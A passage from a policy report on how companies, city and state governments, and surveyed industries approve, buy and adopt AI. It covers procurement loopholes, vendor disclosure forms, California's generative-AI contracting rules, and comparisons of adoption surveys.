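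Italy's regulator had demanded that people be able to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI introduced the consumer setting in April 2023, days before the block ended. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said it came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. The regulator may still have influenced the timing.

Consumers had to opt out to get the protection that businesses had by default. The gap later widened at Anthropic, which in August 2025 began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. Its terms for business customers did not change.

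Limits on retention can also fail for reasons outside the contract. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise.

The better terms a company negotiates apply only when employees use the company's account. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools instead of ones from their employer. A company with an excellent contract can therefore still have its data in consumer accounts, where the developer may train on it.

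Buyers learn less about a product from certification than from its data terms. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it audits itself. An outside firm checks that the organization follows these procedures. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or require a model to refuse dangerous requests. Corporate questionnaires and the prospect of regulation both give developers a reason to get certified, and it is hard to separate their effects.

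There is little public evidence that corporate buyers have asked for changes in how models behave. The restrictions listed in *Chat First, Worry Later* concern people, data and the sharing of output. Large customers may ask for such changes privately, and many employers restricted ChatGPT early on partly because of its mistakes. But they seem to have dealt with mistakes mainly by having staff check the output. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 35% of the new AI-related work created by chatbots was quality review or ethics and compliance work. The employer pays for that checking, so the developer has less reason to make it unnecessary.

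## City and state governments: AI bought outside formal review

A private company can choose how it approves AI, but a city has to follow purchasing rules that mostly predate the technology. These rules typically require competing bids and a negotiated contract for large purchases, but much less for small ones. Many AI tools are cheap or free, so city staff can start using them before anyone with the right expertise has reviewed them.

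### How cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and the others worked in purchasing or human resources. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended entirely on outside suppliers.

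For a large purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, and vendors respond in writing. In one city, about ten employees score each proposal on several criteria, then meet to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. The city negotiates a contract with the winner, and in some cities the council must approve it.

Even the full process often missed problems specific to AI. IT reviewers checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's systems, but seldom checked how often it was wrong. One team bought a chatbot without ever discussing inaccurate answers with the vendor. If a vendor kept its system behind a paywall, cities also had to sign a contract before they could use it. Several employees did not regret the terms they had agreed to until the system caused harm. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only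 five support calls.

### Five routes around the review

Much of the AI in these cities never went through the full process.

| Route | How the AI arrives | Why the usual checks don't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Free online service | An employee opens an account | There is no payment to approve and no contract to negotiate |
| Cheap subscription | An employee pays with a city purchasing card | The price is below the threshold for bidding, so the vendor's standard terms apply |
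| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides the tool | The city spends nothing, so its spending controls may not apply |
| "Piggyback" contract | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | The city skips the competition and often doesn't renegotiate the terms |
| Update to existing software | The vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses | The city reviewed the product before it contained AI |

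The thresholds are meant to let reviewers concentrate on the riskiest purchases, with price as the measure of risk. Price is a tolerable measure for office furniture but a bad one for a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, because employees can paste residents' medical details into it. If a city requires bids for purchases above $10,000 and 100 employees each buy a subscription for $240 a year, the city spends $24,000 a year on chatbots without any purchase coming near the threshold.

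An IT director in one city said departments could make purchases below the threshold with hardly anyone else knowing. He recalled an employee who used a free AI transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. Cities can choose to close these routes, as another city does by requiring central review of everything that involves a vendor, including donations.

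Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside formal purchasing. This is plausible, but they did not count purchases. A city that can't see its employees' free accounts probably couldn't supply the figures.

### What went wrong in three purchases

Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free, as a "philanthropic gift". *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, a Tech Policy Press article by the same research team, describes what appears to be this case. Because the city paid nothing, the agreement did not trigger the usual council debate and vote. Key officials and council members did not know the partnership existed, so they could not ask what the software did or whom it affected. The problem here was the secrecy, and this account does not cover whether the software's predictions were any good.

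Another city in the study had bought a gunshot detection system and wanted to check that it was still working well. The vendor didn't share performance results or explain how to measure performance, so the city's staff had to invent their own metrics and do the testing themselves. A review before purchase could have required the vendor to report results regularly.

AI systems bought through formal purchasing can also cause harm. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency signed a contract worth roughly $50 million with Fast Enterprises for a system called MiDAS, which included automated fraud detection. Over the next two years, MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group. The state replaced it in 2022 with a Deloitte system expected to cost about $78 million over ten years. Much of the harm fell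 on the people accused, who had no part in the purchase.

The contracts rarely address such risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as about transparency and 2.4% as about fairness and accountability. These percentages measure how much of the text covers a subject, not how well a contract protects people, because one strict clause can matter more than ten vague ones. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a missing protection can do harm for years.

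### Reviews that don't depend on a purchase

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review run by IT staff. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and specialists then assess the risk. Because the employee's request starts the review, the review can cover free tools that purchasing staff would never see.

These reviews can be quick. One reviewer said a colleague with a low-risk request could proceed the next day. For high-risk tools, one city requires further assessment, rules for use and regular monitoring after deployment. San José and Colorado also sort AI purchases by risk, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends their approach to other states.

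The reviewers' authority matters as much as their expertise. In one city, the council required the review. When a vendor told Rebecca, an IT leader there, that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused the purchase. In other cities, the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

A review also works only if employees ask for it. One city built its review into the online system it uses for all purchases, so staff there are fairly confident of catching any AI that comes through that system. Most of the others had no such system, and their IT staff often heard about a product only when formal bidding began.

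### The GovAI Coalition's shared forms

Small governments can save effort by sharing questions and contract terms. San José founded the GovAI Coalition for this purpose in November 2023, and the coalition says it had more than 850 public agencies as members by August 2025. It offers templates for an AI policy, an incident response plan and a vendor agreement. The agreement requires vendors to fix problems and let the government monitor and audit their AI's performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important.

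The coalition's best-known form is the AI FactSheet, which asks vendors 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, testing and known limitations. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to fill out a FactSheet for each AI system they plan to sell to governments.

The completed forms contain much less than a reviewer would need. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored the answers on 39 forms from 1 to 3. Sixteen forms got the top score on the tool's intended use and limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data, often for statements that could describe almost any model. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

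Vendors gave no performance results on 21 of the 39 forms. On 18 of those 21, they mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing, which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the test contained. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products.

Interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and worry that competitors will read them. Public records laws add to that worry. Many vendors also build on a model from a larger developer, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on. If vendors don't know this, a stricter form would not help much unless the large developers also disclosed more.

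The forms come from vendors that were willing to fill them in, and vendors that refuse may well disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and evaluating the product through audits, pilots or the buyer's own tests. The coalition mostly checks that forms are complete, so a finished form is weak evidence that a product is safe.

The coalition also helps governments reuse one another's contracts through Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*. This saves a small city months of work and can give it terms it could not have negotiated alone. But if the first government forgot to ask for test results, every city that adopts its contract will also be missing that requirement.

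### When vendors refuse

Some vendors cooperated with the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. A drone company, for example, explained where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid flying there, which probably made residents safer.

The researchers heard many more stories of refusal. Vendors declined to:

- say whether they would train their models on the city's data
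- say whether their training data included copyrighted material
- report accuracy separately for different demographic groups
- let cities opt out of new AI features

A city can stop using a product it doesn't depend on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Leaving office software that the whole city uses is much harder, and several employees struggled to turn off AI features in such products. A review of such software may therefore come too late, as it did with Microsoft's GCC High in the federal government.

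The study doesn't show how common refusals are, because it didn't count requests or answers. Employees may also remember a difficult vendor better than a helpful one. And some vendors may have refused because they couldn't meet the demands. Unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*.

### California's purchasing rules

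California's rules for state departments block several ways around formal review that cities leave open. California DGS's *Chapter 2300*, part of the state's contracting manual, covers purchases of generative AI "regardless of dollar amount". Before buying, a department needs confirmation from its chief information officer. Every purchase also requires a risk assessment, whatever the expected level of risk, according to Industry Insider.

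Vendors must disclose generative AI in their bids for California state contracts, including AI they only use to do the work if it materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract's performance. The state can disqualify a vendor that hides it. If the assessment finds moderate or high risk, the department must add special terms to the contract. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* prohibits changes to these terms, or to the state's other standard terms, without the state's prior approval.

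The rules also cover software updates. Contract managers must look for generative AI that the vendor has added or modified since the last disclosure and report it to the chief information officer. This is the right check for AI added to an existing product, but it depends on a manager noticing the new feature or the vendor disclosing it.

The manual leaves three gaps. It governs state departments, so a California city can still set its own thresholds. It regulates purchasing, so an employee's free account may not be covered unless another policy applies. It also defines generative AI as a system that can produce content such as text or images, so a tool that only scores people for fraud, as part of MiDAS did, would not count, even though it could do far more damage than a drafting assistant.

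There is no good public evidence yet on how well departments comply. Under the manual, departments should begin the description of each such purchase in the state's contract register with "GenAI". Auditors could therefore compare the register with a list of products known to contain generative AI and estimate how many purchases departments have failed to label.

In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations (State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026)). The order does not have the force of law or tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Any resulting certification could also be as vague as many FactSheets, since vendors would be describing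 their own policies.

### Whether strict gates push risk onto smaller buyers

If federal agencies and large companies demand more of vendors, the riskier products might end up with cities and small states. Vendors could redirect their sales to buyers who ask fewer questions, or sell the same product to them on weaker terms. But small buyers could also face more risk because they lack reviewers, in which case the larger buyers' stricter rules would not be the cause.

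The shortage of reviewers has the best support. Many employees, particularly in smaller cities, felt behind on AI, and some staff in cities without AI standards did not know what to ask vendors. Employees in smaller cities were also less likely to know about groups that could help them. Even in a large city, a privacy manager could not tell whether a vendor's reported performance figures were good. The evidence about small cities is limited, since only three of the 19 interviewees worked in cities with fewer than 200,000 residents. But it fits what surveys found at poorly resourced hospitals.

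There is some evidence that cities got weak contract terms, but not that strict approval rules caused them. Cities that buy below the threshold accept the vendor's standard terms, and some could not stop vendors from training on their data. OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum requires federal agencies to prevent such training without consent. But the interviews ended in June 2024, before that memorandum and GSA's contract clause, so neither can explain the terms those cities got. Nobody seems to have compared a federal and a city contract for the same product.

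Strict federal review can even help smaller buyers. The discount that GSA negotiated with OpenAI in September 2026 also covers state and local governments, and it includes the version of ChatGPT that passed FedRAMP's review. A city that could not review ChatGPT's security itself can therefore buy a version that FedRAMP has approved.

It is unclear whether vendors that fail a stricter buyer's review turn to cities instead. Johnson and colleagues asked city employees how they buy AI, but not whether a vendor had first failed such a review. A study could test this by checking whether vendors that failed or abandoned FedRAMP then increased their sales to cities faster than vendors that passed.

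Such a shift would not always mean more risk. In March, Newsom ordered the state's information security chief to review new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks, and to help departments keep buying from a company if its designation was improper. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic because the company insisted on safety limits, so a state that bought Claude would not be buying a product that had failed a safety test.

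If cities' main problem is a lack of reviewers, weaker federal rules would do little for them, but shared reviewers might help a great deal. Some of the employees interviewed wanted a third party to vet products for them. In September 2026 California passed a law to certify independent organizations that assess AI for safety risks. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish the criteria for applicants by May 1, 2027.

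## What adoption surveys show across sectors

In American surveys, finance uses far more AI than retail, and health care uses about as much as the average business, even though finance and health care are heavily regulated. This suggests that approval rules aren't the main influence on AI use. But these industries differ in many ways besides their rules, and the figures depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

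### Firms that use AI and people who use it

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American employers whether they have used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. In the period ending November 1, 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

Older figures from the same survey are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. Willison (2026) traces the changes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot just for emails could answer no. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Some firms will have adopted AI in between, but the new question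 probably explains most of the increase.

In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" and gave AI as the former name. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Other surveys differ in whom they cover and what they measure. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports the official adoption figure for EU firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Gallup asks American employees about their employers and themselves, and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) draws on a separate survey of workers.

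| Who answers | What counts as a yes | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employers (Census Bureau) | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | To November 1, 2026 | 25% |
| EU firms with at least 10 staff (Eurostat) | The firm uses at least one of eight AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
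| US employees (Gallup) | The employer has integrated AI to improve its practices | February 2026 | 41% |
| US workers (Federal Reserve) | The worker uses generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |

Much of the difference between the American figures comes from firm size. Most employers are small, but large firms employ a big share of workers and use more AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse a longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau attached to its survey from November 2025 to February 2026. They found that about 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Weighting by employment therefore closes more than half of the gap between 18% of firms and 41% of workers.

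Some of the rest is use by workers whose firm doesn't count itself as a user. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. The difference is not an estimate of shadow use, because the question about workers covered the last six months and the one about the firm only two weeks, as the North Carolina Department of Commerce notes, and because the firm may have been happy for its workers to use AI.

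Adoption rates also show little about how much firms use AI. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

Only about 10% of the businesses contacted for the Census survey's longer questionnaire responded. With 117,000 responses, random error in the national figure would be a few tenths of a percentage point. But if firms interested in AI were more likely to respond, the resulting error could be much larger.

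### Finance against retail and construction

In the Census survey that closed on May 3, 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Office work probably explains much of the gap between finance and retail, as with Gallup's figures for employees in the two industries. Finance also has decades of digital records for older kinds of machine learning.

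It is fairer to compare finance with another industry where most people work at desks. The table compares finance with both retail and technology. The Census Bureau's nearest category to technology is "information", which includes software and publishing. The figure for technology workers comes from North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026).

| Measure | Finance | Retail | Technology or information |
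|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI frequently, late 2025 | 40% | 19% | About 60% |
| Firms that use AI, spring 2026 | 34% | 14% | 40% |

Finance is about 20 points ahead of retail on both measures. It is 20 points behind technology among employees and 6 points behind among firms. Comparing finance with an industry that has more office work than retail therefore reverses the result. The comparison with technology still doesn't measure the effect of regulation, because technology companies make AI products and employ people who enjoy trying them. They would probably be ahead of banks even if banks had no model risk rules.

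Professional services, such as consulting and engineering, may be a better match for finance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that between 50% and 60% of very large firms used AI in each of three sectors: information, professional services and finance. These firms are similar in size and mostly do office work, so this is the most useful comparison. The similar rates make it less likely that financial regulation has a very large effect on whether firms use AI at all. But a 10-point range could hide a moderate effect, and a bank that uses AI only to write marketing copy counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

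Most sector figures count each firm once, so a two-person insurance agency has the same weight as JPMorgan. In early October 2026, the six-survey average for AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine, according to Willison. Finance's 33.9% therefore mostly reflects small firms, which bank supervisors' model rules barely affect. The surveys of British financial firms, in which about 86% used AI, cover a very different group.

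Construction and hospitality have much less office work. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that construction, accommodation and transport lag behind in adopting AI in the euro area. IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* gives Eurostat figures, apparently from 2024, showing that 48.7% of information and communication firms and over 30% of professional firms used AI, but fewer than 16% did in every other sector covered. Approval rules are probably not the reason for building contractors' low adoption, since most of their staff work on site, doing manual work that a chatbot can't do.

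Eurostat's survey can't supply the other half of this comparison because it leaves out finance. According to EU Reporter, it also leaves out public administration, education and health. The official European source therefore lacks data on most of the sectors with the strictest approval rules.

EU countries share the same data protection law and the same AI Act, so comparing them tests whether those rules explain differences in adoption. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a 17-point rise from the previous year, which means about 38% of Finnish firms used AI in 2025. In Bulgaria the 2025 figure was 8.6%, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. National authorities may enforce the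 law differently, but the shared rules can't explain a fourfold difference between the two countries. Finland's rise in a single year also shows how quickly any of these numbers goes out of date.

*Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The government's researchers interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Real estate ranked second among industries, at 45%. Estate agents write many property descriptions, so this high ranking also fits the idea that the type of work matters more than how tightly an industry is regulated.

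AI adoption in health care is harder to explain mainly by regulation. In the period ending November 1, 25.3% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, almost exactly the national rate. Kent Applied finds that AI was roughly half as common in nursing homes and other residential care as in outpatient services such as doctors' offices, although both handle medical records. The health care and social assistance category also includes child care, and most of its businesses are not hospitals, so these figures cannot replace the hospital surveys.

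### Public and private employees

Approval rules might also affect adoption in government, where staff face security reviews, purchasing rules and, in federal agencies, OMB's requirements. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports Gallup's finding that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 41% in the private sector. But 25% of private-sector employees used it at least several times a week, compared with 21% in the public sector.

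This four-point gap probably understates how far government is behind, because office work is more common there. Suppose that 40% of office workers and 8% of other workers use AI frequently, and that the share of office workers is ten points higher in government. These three numbers are invented. Government's rate should then be higher than the private sector's by:

0.10 × (40 − 8) = 3.2 percentage points

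That would put it at 28.2%. The actual figure is 21%, so the adjusted gap is about seven points instead of four.

Approval rules could account for some of those seven points, but so could management. In Gallup's survey, 37% of public employees said their organization had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% of private employees. Supportive managers do not close the gap. Among employees whose managers support AI, in organizations that have adopted it, 65% in the public sector and 80% in the private sector used AI frequently. Makridis suggests that federal agencies' earlier focus on risk sometimes slowed adoption. That is plausible, but Gallup's public sector also includes state workers, to whom the federal rules don't apply.

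Despite the gap, the share of public employees who use AI at work rose from 17% in the second quarter of 2023 to 28% a year later and 43% by the end of 2025. Government security reviews and OMB's 2024 safeguards were in place for much of that period and did not prevent the growth, though it might have been faster without them.

Federal inventories also show rapid growth, but they count AI uses rather than people. Agencies listed about 3,600 uses in 2025, 70% more than the year before. Without the roughly 400 that NASA added, the increase would have been about 50%.

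GAO found 32 generative AI uses in the inventories of 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. The agencies' total AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110 over the same period, so generative AI accounted for nearly half of the increase.

The number of entries in an agency's AI inventory is a poor measure of adoption. A chatbot available to everyone at HHS can be one entry, and so can a model that three scientists use. Agencies can also report routine uses collectively, which lowers the count where chatbots have spread most. However, an agency that searches its offices more thoroughly will find old uses it had never listed. OMB's rules gave agencies a reason to search, so stricter oversight may have increased the number of recorded uses even where it slowed adoption.

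### What firms say stops them

Surveys of non-users find different main obstacles, mostly because they cover different firms. Eurostat asks only firms that have considered AI but don't use it. The Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, many of which had presumably never considered it. The table compares EU results from the AI Council at BCCI with North Carolina results from the state's Department of Commerce. Firms could give more than one reason.

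| Reason | EU firms that considered AI, 2025 | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Not useful, or not applicable to the business | 18% | 63% |
| Lack of expertise or knowledge | 70% | 22% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | – |
| Privacy (in North Carolina, also security) | 53% | 22% |
| Too expensive | – | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | Included in expertise | 6% |

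Among the North Carolina firms, privacy and security rank well below lack of need but above cost. In the EU figures, legal and privacy concerns rank second and third, behind lack of expertise. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the EU results for larger companies, where cost also ranks below both concerns. Cost may matter more to firms that want to expand their use of AI. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that high costs and skill shortages block wider use among small and medium-sized companies.

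The high European percentages cover only the firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, which were 11% of those in the survey's scope. Another 20% already used AI. The remaining 69% or so had neither used nor considered it, and Eurostat didn't ask them why. About half of the 11% cited legal uncertainty and about half cited privacy, so each reason was given by about 6% of all firms in scope.

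These concerns are more common in large companies. Of all EU firms with at least 250 employees, 9.3% cited privacy, compared with 8.0% of those with 50 to 249. But more than half of the large firms already used AI and so had no reason to name an obstacle. Dividing by the share of non-users shows that about 21% of large non-users cited privacy, compared with 11% of medium-sized ones. Large non-users also cited missing expertise more often (23% against 15%), perhaps because more of them had seriously considered AI. The difference is larger for privacy, though, as one would expect if large companies' lawyers and security staff sometimes refuse approval.

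The share of firms that cite an obstacle doesn't measure how much adoption that obstacle prevents. In Denmark, 15.4% of medium-sized firms said a lack of expertise had stopped them from adopting AI, compared with 14.0% in Finland and 10.5% across the EU. Yet Markeviciute notes that Denmark and Finland normally lead in AI adoption. Firms there may have thought about AI more and so discovered more of the difficulties. Danish workers' answers about employers' restrictions have a similar limitation, since many also cited a lack of training.

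Legal uncertainty is also different from a deployment gate. Eurostat's results do not include waiting for approval among the reasons for not using AI. A firm that cites unclear legal consequences may have a compliance department that rejected a particular product, or an owner who read about a fine and never asked a lawyer.
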